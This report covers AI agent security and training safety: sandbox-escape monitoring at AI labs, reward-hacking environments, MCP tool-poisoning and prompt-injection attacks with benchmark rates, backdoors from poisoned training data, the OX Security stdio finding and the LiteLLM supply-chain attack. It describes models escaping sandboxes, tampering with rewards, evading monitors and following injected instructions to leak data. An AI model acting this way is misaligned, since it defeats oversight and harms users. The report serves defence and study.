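Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. According to the same post, OpenAI had designed its network controls so that one compromised service could not by itself give a model internet access. The September incident suggests that OpenAI had not yet achieved this everywhere.

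During the September pause, OpenAI also proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI. It now includes the results of its agents' attacks on its own systems in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. The company makes this decision itself, although its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review it.

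### Monitoring without teaching evasion

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier that detects attempts to escape. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier. For evaluations, a similar classifier blocks a flagged tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

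Using such a classifier in training can reward agents for evading it, a problem that evaluations don't have. Suppose two of eight agents try to leave the sandbox, and the classifier catches one. If the trainer gives the caught agent a reward of 0 and the other full marks for an answer it found outside, GRPO reinforces the undetected escape. Anthropic says it modified the training classifier to avoid rewarding evasion but does not explain how. A trainer could exclude caught attempts from the group, as the painting environment in OpenEnv does after a timeout. The caught attempt would then have no direct effect on the update, but the undetected escape would still get its reward.

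Anthropic tested new monitors that depend on the agent's written reasoning on its incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's argument that everything was simulated as sound. The classifiers that block actions in real time reliably detected the behaviour.

### Environments that reward cheating

Anthropic also looked for causes in the training environments. It says that tasks an agent can cheat on, or can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to harmful behaviour. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, configuration errors and rewards that an agent could exploit.

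Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that learning to cheat on ordinary tasks can make a model more likely to cross access limits. It doesn't measure how much a normal mix of environments contributes to this behavior, because every environment in the experiment was defective and another language model simulated all the tools' responses.

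The link to the real incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments were partly responsible, but in a later assessment it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case. Such reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more frequent as training went on.

Anthropic advises evaluators to confirm that each task can be solved, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish. The same precaution makes sense for training. If a stored copy of the web lacks the page an agent needs, the only way to find the correct answer may be to reach the real internet.

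## Poisoned tool descriptions: when one server misdirects the use of another

An agent can also do harm with the tools it is supposed to use. The agent-security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). It connected the code editor Cursor to a trusted MCP server with a tool for sending emails and a malicious one with a tool for adding two numbers. The adding tool's description contained an instruction about the email tool. When the user asked for an email to a particular person, the agent sent it to the attacker instead and didn't mention the change. The agent did not have to call the adding tool for the attack to work. Invariant Labs named this kind of attack tool poisoning.

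### One context for every server

Suppose a user connects her agent to a stranger's weather server and her employer's email server. The harness fetches both tool lists and puts them into the same model context:

```json
[{"name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Returns the forecast for a city. <instruction about send_email>"},
 {"name": "send_email",
  "description": "Sends a message to the given address."}]
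```

The words in angle brackets stand for an instruction that the user may never see, because many clients show only a simplified version of a tool's description. The model receives both descriptions as one body of text, and no MCP rule stops one tool's description from giving instructions about another tool. If the user asks the agent to email the Lisbon forecast to Ana, the model may put a different address in its call to `send_email`. Neither the email server's schema nor MCP's authorisation rules catch the mistake, because the address and the access token are both valid.

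Malicious text can also arrive in a tool's result, even if the server isn't malicious, because a tool that fetches web pages or emails passes on any malicious text they contain. A server can also present a harmless description for the user to approve and replace it later, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. A check at installation could find an instruction already in a description, but not one that appears later in a new version or a result.

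An attack written for tool results may fail in a tool description. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved malicious texts from an older benchmark's tool results into tool descriptions. The moved texts succeeded against a small Qwen3 model in 0.1% of cases, compared with 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. The researchers suggest that a result has more influence because it is the newest text in the context, whereas an instruction in a description has to specify when it applies. A model that resists one kind of attack may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

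### Risky combinations

In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that needed no malicious server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The attacker posts an issue containing instructions in the user's public repository, where anyone can report a problem.
2. The user asks Claude 4 Opus, connected to GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the issue, follows the instructions and opens the user's private repositories.
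4. It publishes what it found in a pull request on the public repository, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

GitHub's server worked as designed, so a change to its code alone could not fix the problem. The developer Simon Willison calls the combination behind it the "lethal trifecta" in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*:

| Ingredient | GitHub demonstration | Weather and email example |
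|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | The public issue | The weather tool's description |
| Private data | The private repositories | The user's message |
| A way out | The public pull request | `send_email` |

Each ingredient may be acceptable alone. For example, an agent that reads strangers' issues but has no private data has nothing to leak. In the GitHub case, one server supplied all three ingredients. In the other example, the user created the combination by connecting two servers, and neither server's developer could have prevented it.

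In 2026, Noma Security, which sells security products, published an analysis of hundreds of popular MCP servers. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports that half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted text and had access to sensitive data. This figure reflects what the tools could do, not successful attacks.

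In figures from Pynt, another security vendor, risk appears to grow with the number of servers. Pynt classed 9% of individual servers as fully exploitable without human approval and 52% of three-server systems as high risk. *MCP Poses Security Risks* gives the same figure for three servers, 36% for two, and about 92% for ten. If the risk came only from the exploitable 9%, it would be 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%, with three servers. If Pynt's two ratings are comparable, the rest of the 52% comes from servers that are safe alone but not together.

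An attack can also do damage without sending data anywhere. In July 2025, a hacker used a GitHub pull request to add instructions to Amazon's Q coding extension that told the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Meta's "Rule of Two" warns against combining untrusted input, sensitive access and the power to change state or communicate externally. The rule covers this attack because wiping files changes state, although Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) presents the attack as a failure of the rule. A narrower check that looks only for ways to leak data would miss it.

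### Attack rates from 2025 to 2026

MCPTox was an early attempt to measure tool poisoning on a large scale. Wang, Gao and colleagues built 1,348 test cases from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers. Each case paired a harmless request with a poisoned tool whose description was written to make the agent misuse a legitimate tool. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%.

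The most effective attacks changed an argument in a call the user had requested, such as an email's recipient. They succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% and 36.7% for two kinds of attack that made the agent call an unrelated tool. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the attacks' average success rate across four model sizes from 15.0% to 44.5%. The results for model size were mixed, although Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models are often more vulnerable. With reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model was safer than the 32-billion one.

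These models are now old, and MCPTox counted the calls they wrote without running them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the calls. In July 2026, they tested 18 models with 45 attacks in 12 setups, 11 of them agent frameworks and one a direct connection to the model. Each agent had an honest server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a file with a planted secret. An attack counted as successful if, for example, the agent made a call that contained the secret or the attacker's address. The overall success rate was 22.9%, but it varied widely between models:

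| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer models were not always safer, since Mistral's rate doubled from one version to the next. Training with real tools doesn't seem to make a model resistant by itself either, since DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained extensively this way and still had a high rate.

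The rates in the two studies are not comparable. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here. Part of the difference could come from models that struggle to use tools, because a model that makes no call also makes no harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so low rates don't always indicate resistance. The evidence of resistance is stronger for the newest Claude models. Opus 4.8, for example, explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. But in four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the prompt injection and made the harmful call anyway.

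Only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks delivered the secret to the attacker's web address. This figure probably understates the harm, because about half of the successes were calls to a tool on the malicious server itself. The experiment only recorded these calls, but a real attacker running that server would have received everything the agent put in them.

Shaikh and Montaruli used the same attacks on every model, but an attacker can also adapt to a particular one. *A2M* (2026) presents software that repeatedly rewrites a tool's description and results based on how an agent responds. GLM-4.6 chose the malicious tool 93.6% of the time, and attacks that tried to control its behaviour succeeded 74.4% of the time. When the researchers used the same texts on four other models without adapting them, these rates fell to 63.6% and 24.5%. A low success rate for published attacks may therefore overstate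 a model's safety against someone who can test new attacks on it.

Some weaknesses in the interface also remain with better models. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on tools that web pages offer to agents. Attacks that relied on a description's wording were up to 18 percentage points less successful on average against the newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) than against the older ones (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). But in two attacks that relied on the malicious tool's presence, the newer models called it 94% and 100% of the time.

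### Checks in the harness

In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, no framework checked tool descriptions for malicious instructions. In nine of the 12 setups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. Two frameworks had lower rates for reasons unrelated to checking descriptions. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 attacks that copied a legitimate tool's name. This rule also blocks legitimate servers whose tool names clash. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks requested.

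The highest rate, 34.4%, was in smolagents, which presents tools as Python objects and has the model write code. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that models learned to resist attacks mainly in structured tool definitions. If so, OpenEnv could carry a similar risk when it lets agents call tools from Python.

**Scanning descriptions** catches the most obvious attacks. A scanner that looked for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length stopped 20 of the 45 attacks. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), mostly because they referred to another tool for a good reason, such as advising the agent to use a newer file-reading tool. At that rate, the agent with 94 tools in Luo and colleagues' benchmark would face about seven false alarms. The scanner missed attacks in other languages, and one such group, which presented the theft as a compliance step, succeeded 66.0%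 of the time. It also checks descriptions one at a time, whereas ShareLock, an attack summarised in *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026), spreads its instructions over several.

**Pinning descriptions** guards against later changes. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the description, and blocks the tool if the hash changes. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this but did not measure its effect. Pinning can't help if the description was malicious from the start, and someone has to review every legitimate update. It also helps trainers, because a changed description can alter the task partway through a run. But a tool can misbehave without changing its description. In the *Trust No Tool* (2026) benchmark, malicious tools behave almost normally until the agent's final call contains certain values.

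The developers of these frameworks mostly consider such checks someone else's job. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass descriptions on unchanged. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that applications should protect users by reviewing tool calls. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Anyone who connects a server they don't trust therefore has to add the checks themselves.

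### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Other defences assume that some malicious text will get through. With **separate contexts**, one model would read the weather server's descriptions and return only a temperature and a code for rain or sun. Another model would write the email without seeing the weather server's text. This requires extra model calls, and it works only if the first model's output is narrowly restricted, because a free-text summary could contain the malicious instruction. For GitHub, Invariant Labs suggests a simpler rule that an agent may access only one repository per session. This would have stopped the demonstration, but it also prevents tasks that need two repositories. *A2M* tested controls on how information flows between tools and found that they reduced the risk without removing it.

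**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the access its task needs. A token that covered only the public repository would have kept the agent from reading the salary and travel plans, however convincing the issue was. But someone has to decide in advance what each task needs and issue credentials for it. Noma recommends credentials that belong to one user and expire, because an attack on a shared account can use all of that account's permissions.

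**Human approval** works best for rare, irreversible actions, and its effectiveness depends on what the person sees. Cursor asked for confirmation in Invariant Labs' experiments, but in a test where the attack stole a private key, the dialog left out part of the arguments, including the key. In the GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop asked for approval of each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

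**Warnings in the prompt** are easy to add but unreliable. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites an experiment by Singh and Mittal in which the same prompt-based defence could help one model and harm another. A developer would have to retest the wording after changing models.

**Training for resistance** may explain why the newest Claude models all had rates below 2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had rates between 12% and 15%. Shaikh and Montaruli consider each company's investment in alignment the most likely reason for the differences between models. But they did not compare versions of one model with and without such training. Similar attacks may also have appeared in the newer models' training data, because the tests built on published techniques. The study also doesn't show whether resistance makes a model less likely to follow legitimate instructions in tool descriptions.

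### Poisoned results in training data

A prompt injection in ordinary use affects the session in which it occurs, but one in training could also change how the model behaves in later sessions. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues tested this in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), using τ-bench's simulated shop. They put a malicious instruction into the results of a compliance-logging tool, and a teacher model followed it and leaked customer details. They then trained a smaller model on 4,000 recordings of the teacher's work, about 200 of which contained the attack.

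The smaller model followed the same instruction in 17% of tasks before training and in 100% afterwards. Its success rate on ordinary tasks also rose, from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a developer who looked only at task performance would have seen an improvement. In a similar test with a different model and web pages instead of tools, compliance rose from 41% to about 92%.

Checking the recordings before training helped little in the simulated shop. Of four models built to detect harmful content, the most sensitive caught 20.8% of the poisoned recordings but also flagged 50.3% of the clean ones. Removing everything it flagged would still have left 158 poisoned recordings. In a related experiment, Boisvert and colleagues planted the bad examples directly, and 100 were enough to make the attack succeed 97% of the time.

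Boisvert and colleagues then trained a poisoned model further with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack still worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% before. The malicious instruction never appeared during this stage, so GRPO had no chance to penalise the model for obeying it. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can leave an existing backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates) in place, but not that it would create one.

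### From imitation to reinforcement learning

The harmful behaviour in that study came from supervised fine-tuning, which reinforces every action in the selected recordings. GRPO reinforces a harmful action only if it tends to occur in attempts with higher rewards.

Suppose a weather tool's result contains an instruction to send the customer's home address to the weather server, and the evaluator checks only the final forecast. Four of eight attempts follow the instruction. If two of those four give the right forecast, and so do two of the other four, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages of the four attempts that followed the instruction add up to zero, so on average GRPO does not reinforce following it.

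But a malicious server controls its own results. If it gave the forecast only to agents that had sent the address, the four obedient attempts would succeed and the other four would fail. Every obedient attempt would then get +1, and GRPO would make disclosure more likely. The trainer's mask would exclude the server's malicious text from the update, but not the agent's call disclosing the address.

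This route to poisoning MCP training is an inference from how GRPO works and from experiments in other settings. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor during GRPO by poisoning about 2% of the training prompts, without changing the answer-checking program. Their models used no tools. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) is closer in one respect, because the attack comes from the environment. A malicious simulator implanted a backdoor without changing or seeing the rewards, and the backdoored behaviour carried over to real robots, but the agents were not language models.

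An attacker's access depends on how the developer trains the model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) assumes that ordinary web authors cannot reach the stages after pretraining. That assumption is weaker when agents read live web pages during reinforcement learning, as they may have done in DeepSeek's search tasks. Training on stored pages would reduce this exposure.

The environment's supplier may also be the attacker. Some companies train models as a service, with the customer supplying both the environment and the reward. *Bait* (2026) considers a customer who mixes harmful tasks with ordinary ones and rewards the model for completing both. A customer may also weaken the model's safety training by accident, through a badly designed reward. In either case, pinning tool descriptions would not help, because the reward favours the harmful behaviour.

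If the developer controls the evaluator, the same kind of episode could teach the agent to resist poisoned descriptions. An evaluator that read the whole trajectory could give a low reward to any attempt that disclosed the address, even if its forecast was correct. The environment would also need harmless descriptions that refer to other tools. Otherwise, the agent might learn to ignore all such references, including a file server's advice to use its newer tool.

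## Starting servers and sharing gateways: the OX Security finding of April 2026

A malicious tool description does harm only if the model follows it, but a malicious server on the user's own machine can do harm whatever the model does, because it is already running when it sends its tool list. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that several products let outsiders choose which program to start as an MCP server. An outsider could therefore name any command, and the product would run it.

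### How a local server starts

A client can start a local server from a few lines of configuration:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "bank": {
    "command": "python",
    "args": ["bank_server.py"]
  }
}}
```

This way of connecting is known as stdio, short for standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, keeps it and describes these steps:

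1. The client launches the command as a subprocess, a separate program that the client controls.
2. The client writes JSON-RPC requests to the program's standard input, one per line.
3. The program writes its replies to its standard output, also one per line.
4. To finish, the client closes the program's input and waits for it to exit. If it doesn't exit in a reasonable time, the client forces it to stop.

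The client can confirm that the program is an MCP server only when it gets a valid reply, and by then the command has already run. If the configuration names `rm`, a command that deletes files, the operating system deletes the files and the client then reports a failed connection. The program usually runs with the client's permissions.

### What OX Security found

Starting a server this way is safe as long as the developer writes the command and trusts the program. OX's finding concerns products that take the command from someone else. Its researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users enter the command for a server of their own, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They traced it through an adapter by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, to the development kit that Anthropic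 had written for MCP. The risky pattern takes one line:

```python
StdioServerParameters(command=user_command, args=user_arguments)
```

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. One was Letta, a service for building agents. Its web page offered only remote connections, but its server also accepted stdio. The researchers changed the connection type to stdio in a request from the page's "Test connection" button, and Letta's production server ran their command. In IBM's LangFlow, an attacker didn't need an account, because the software gave a session token to any visitor. OX Security found 915 LangFlow installations open to the internet.

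Flowise, another agent builder, had tried to prevent such attacks by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters. One allowed command was `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages. Its `-c` option runs any other command, and the researchers used it to get past the filter.

The attack on the code editor Windsurf began with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a web page to add a server to Windsurf's configuration file. The agent edited the file without first showing the user the change, and the new server's command ran immediately. A successful prompt injection could therefore run a program on the user's machine, as well as misdirect a tool call.

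OX lists ten affected products with identifiers from the public register of software vulnerabilities (two products share one identifier, probably by mistake):

| How an attacker could run a command | Products | Status in OX's report |
|---|---|---|
| Through the web interface, without logging in | Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz | Reported to the developers |
| Through the web interface (login not specified) | GPT Researcher | Reported |
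| With an account | LiteLLM, Bisheng | Patched |
| By changing the connection type in a request | DocsGPT | Patched |
| By getting around a list of allowed commands | Upsonic | Warning |
| Through text that the agent reads | Windsurf | Reported |

The account requirement was weak protection in Bisheng, where anyone could register.

OX also gives much larger figures, including more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The first two measure how widely developers use MCP software, not how many products let an outsider set the command. For example, a program that always starts `bank_server.py` uses the same development kit but doesn't have the fault. The third figure is only an upper limit. The six platforms and ten named products are firmer evidence, and are enough to show that the mistake was common.

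### Who is responsible

Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was expected and declined to change the protocol. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that the behaviour is not a valid vulnerability because it requires "explicit user permission for the file change". This argument fits a code editor that asks its user before changing a configuration file, but not Letta or LangFlow, where the attacker supplies the command and the server's owner never sees a request for permission. OX says that in Windsurf, too, the user had no chance to review the change.

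Anthropic's other argument covers more of the cases. According to OX, the company said that the way stdio runs commands is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes similar arguments from LangChain and the developers of FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers, and criticises them all for leaving the problem to someone else. MCP's maintainers explain in their security policy that a malicious server can already execute code "by virtue of being run", and Model Context Protocol adds that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

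Starting a local server means starting a program, so the protocol can't remove a client's ability to start programs without also removing local servers. The development kit also receives the command as plain text, which doesn't show whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Only the product that collects the text has this information. Most of the responsibility therefore lies with products such as Letta and LangFlow.

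OX argues that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger, and it proposed several changes to the kit:

- **A list of allowed commands** would block `rm`, but many servers start with a general program such as `python` or `npx`, which can run almost anything. Flowise's list failed for this reason.
- **A manifest** of approved servers could fix the whole command, including its arguments. This would be safer, but someone would have to maintain the manifest and approve each new server.
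- **A setting named `allow_unsafe_command_execution`** would make developers state that they accept the risk. It would not stop an attack on a product that had turned it on, but anyone reviewing the code would see the warning.

The third change would have taken Anthropic little work, and the same mistake appeared in ten products, which suggests that developers needed the warning. After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, but developers who don't read the policy would still get no warning from the code.

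The maintainers had recognised part of the problem before OX did. They adopted a proposal by Delimarsky (2025), *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, which requires clients with one-click installation to show the user the full command and ask for approval before running it. The requirement helps people who install servers on their own computers, although Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command anyway. It doesn't cover websites that start servers for their visitors.

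### Environments from third parties

A training environment may also name programs to start, as the task specification in *MCP-Universe RL* does, so loading someone else's environment can mean running their code. OX tested agent products and reported no case involving a training environment, so the risks described here are inferred from how servers start.

A downloaded task file could contain this entry:

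```json
{"name": "calendar", "command": "npx", "args": ["-y", "calendar-tools"]}
```

The entry tells `npx` to fetch a package called `calendar-tools` and run it without asking for confirmation. The file is short and looks harmless, but the code it runs is stored elsewhere. Because the entry gives no version number, the package's owner can also replace the program after a developer has reviewed it. A trainer that starts fresh containers for every batch might then run different code from one batch to the next.

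The damage the program could do depends on where it runs. On the trainer's machine, it might be able to copy the model's weights, read passwords for outside services, or find the hidden tests and reference answers. It could also change rewards. If it changed a single 0 to a 1 in a group of failed attempts, GRPO would reinforce that attempt, so the attacker could choose what the agent learned from the task. A model's resistance to prompt injection would not prevent this, because the model plays no part in the attack.

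Running the server in a container with no weights, evaluator or unnecessary passwords would prevent most of this. However, an environment package may also contain code for the trainer's side, such as a client or an evaluator, that could run outside the container. Developers have to review or isolate this code as well as the server.

During training, asking a person to approve each server start is as impractical as asking them to approve each tool call. A developer could instead review each package once, record its exact version and a hash of its files, and build it into the container image before training. The trainer would then refuse to start anything else. According to Model Context Protocol, MCP's security group still lists verifying the programs that clients start, including packages without fixed versions, as a topic of work.

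A remote server runs its code on someone else's machine, which protects the trainer's files, but it can still attack the client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack during login, when the server tells the client where to find its login information. A malicious server can give an address inside the client's network. On a cloud machine, this could be the address of the internal service that supplies the machine's credentials. If the client requests that address and includes the response in an error message to the server, the credentials leak. The maintainers recommend that clients block such addresses or send these requests through a proxy that blocks them.

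### What a gateway concentrates

In *MCP-Universe RL*, each environment has its own gateway. Many organisations instead send all their agents' calls to outside services through one shared gateway. This can make a system easier to control, but it also gives an attacker more to gain from a single break-in:

| Part of the gateway | Benefit to the operator | Consequence if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
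| Credentials | Agents can use a service without receiving its password | The attacker gets the passwords for every service |
| Access rules | One change applies to all agents | The attacker can remove a restriction everywhere |
| Logs | One record covers calls to many services | The attacker can read private data or delete evidence |
| Routing | The operator can cut off a malicious server at once | The attacker can redirect calls or change the replies |
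| Software | The operator has one program to patch | One malicious release affects every connected service |

If a trainer calls a language-model evaluator through the gateway, the gateway's log may contain the reference answers, and an agent that could read the log could copy them. An attacker who could use the gateway's routing to change the evaluator's replies could set the rewards without tampering with the environment.

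A gateway that starts stdio servers can also let an attacker turn a small fault elsewhere into control of a machine. Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe an attack in which a malicious server sends the client a login address that runs JavaScript inside the client. The script steals the client's token for a local proxy and uses it to request a new "server", which makes the proxy run the attacker's command. The maintainers therefore recommend that such proxies run each server in a sandbox, restrict its access to files, log every start and require extra authorisation for dangerous commands.

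### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets an application use models from many companies. It mainly routes calls to models, not tools, so a trainer would most likely use it for an evaluator or for a model that writes tasks. In March 2026, an attacker put a password-stealing program into two of its releases. This attack was separate from the fault OX found in LiteLLM's MCP configuration.

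According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions of the package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on March 24 on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Their code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and secrets in the program's settings, then sent what it found to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own.

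LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and apparently used stolen credentials to upload the two versions directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub never contained the malicious program, so a developer who reviewed that code before installing the package from PyPI would have missed it.

Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the malicious code, even if no application used the library, because the package included a type of file that Python runs automatically. The same method would work in a package containing a training environment. A developer who installed such a package on the training machine just to inspect its tools could run the malicious code before looking at them.

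Users could also receive LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers may install it as a dependency. Anyone whose software fetched the newest version during those 40 minutes could have been affected. Users of LiteLLM's official container image for the gateway were safe because the image specified exact package versions. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about the danger of automatic updates than of gateways themselves.

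Pinning a dependency to one version keeps out a malicious release, but it also keeps old faults in place. A developer who stayed on a version from before March 24 would still have had to update to get the patch for the fault that OX reported. In a similar attack on May 11, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of them Mistral's library for using its models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and doesn't install that library.

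### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a security breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* also reports the confirmation. A later summary from the OECD's incident monitor puts the number of affected organisations at more than 2,500, but the summary is AI-generated (OECD, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, 2026).

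It is less certain what the attackers took from Mercor. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had exposed customers' datasets. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the group's claims.

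Neither company statements nor news reports confirm that attackers obtained training tasks with their reference answers. If they did, agents with live web access could copy any answers that were published, and a company that used some of the tasks as tests could no longer be sure that a high score reflected skill.

### Whether one gateway is safer than many connections

Without a gateway, each environment may need its own copy of every password. If 128 environments each use three outside services, the operator has 384 copies to protect and must change a leaked password in 128 places. A gateway keeps the three passwords in one place, and each environment needs only a temporary token to use it. The operator can stop one agent by revoking its token, without disturbing the other 127.

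But a gateway also makes the worst case worse. If 20 services each have their own server and password, and each server has an independent 1% chance of a break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, but each break-in exposes only one password. A gateway with the same 1% chance would have fewer break-ins, but each would expose all 20 passwords. The expected loss is 0.2 passwords a year in both cases. The separate servers are therefore safer if losing all 20 passwords at once is more than 20 times as harmful as losing one. The gateway may still be safer if the operator maintains it better than 20 separate servers, making a break-in less likely.

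The benefits also depend on how the operator sets up the gateway. If it uses one shared credential for every agent, an outside shop's log will show all the orders as coming from one customer. Only the gateway's own log can then connect an order to an episode, so each episode needs a separate token for the gateway. The maintainers prohibit a related shortcut, in which an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and passes it on, partly because this makes it harder to tell who made a call. They also recommend starting with narrow permissions and recording every request for wider ones.

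The July revision of MCP makes some of these controls easier to build. A gateway can now route requests by a header that names the method, instead of inspecting the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A second header names the tool, so a gateway could block `transfer_money` in the same way. The amount is still in the body of the message, so the gateway must read the body to enforce a limit of 50 euros. Messages sent over stdio have no headers, so header-based filtering doesn't work for them.

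These rules don't apply to calls that bypass the gateway. An agent with a shell and an open network connection could contact a service directly, and a stdio server inside its sandbox would answer calls that never reach the gateway. The gateway's log can be complete only if the network blocks every other route.

### Servers without a login

Some operators have no access control. In January 2026, Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reported that a scan had found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet that didn't require a login. Every server in a random sample responded without one. Techzine attributes the problem to MCP's early design, which made authentication optional, and to developers who set up personal assistants on rented servers without securing them.

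A missing login is a different fault from the one OX reported. It lets a stranger use the tools a server already offers, whereas OX's attacks let a stranger start new programs. The two faults have the same effect if one of the tools is a shell. The risk from the 1,862 servers therefore depends on their tools, which the count doesn't cover. A server that searches public documentation may not need a login, but one that reads its owner's email does. Dividing the count by OX's 7,000 accessible servers wouldn't give a valid rate, because the two figures come from different searches at different times.

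Training environments can easily fall into this group, because developers may leave out the login on a server that only their own trainer should reach. If the server is accidentally open to the internet, a stranger could change its data during an episode, and the evaluator would score the agent on the result. MCP's login rules cover connections over HTTP but not stdio. The maintainers recommend stdio for servers on the same machine as the client, because it limits access to the client that started the server. If a local server uses HTTP, they recommend requiring a token or using a restricted channel between programs on that machine.
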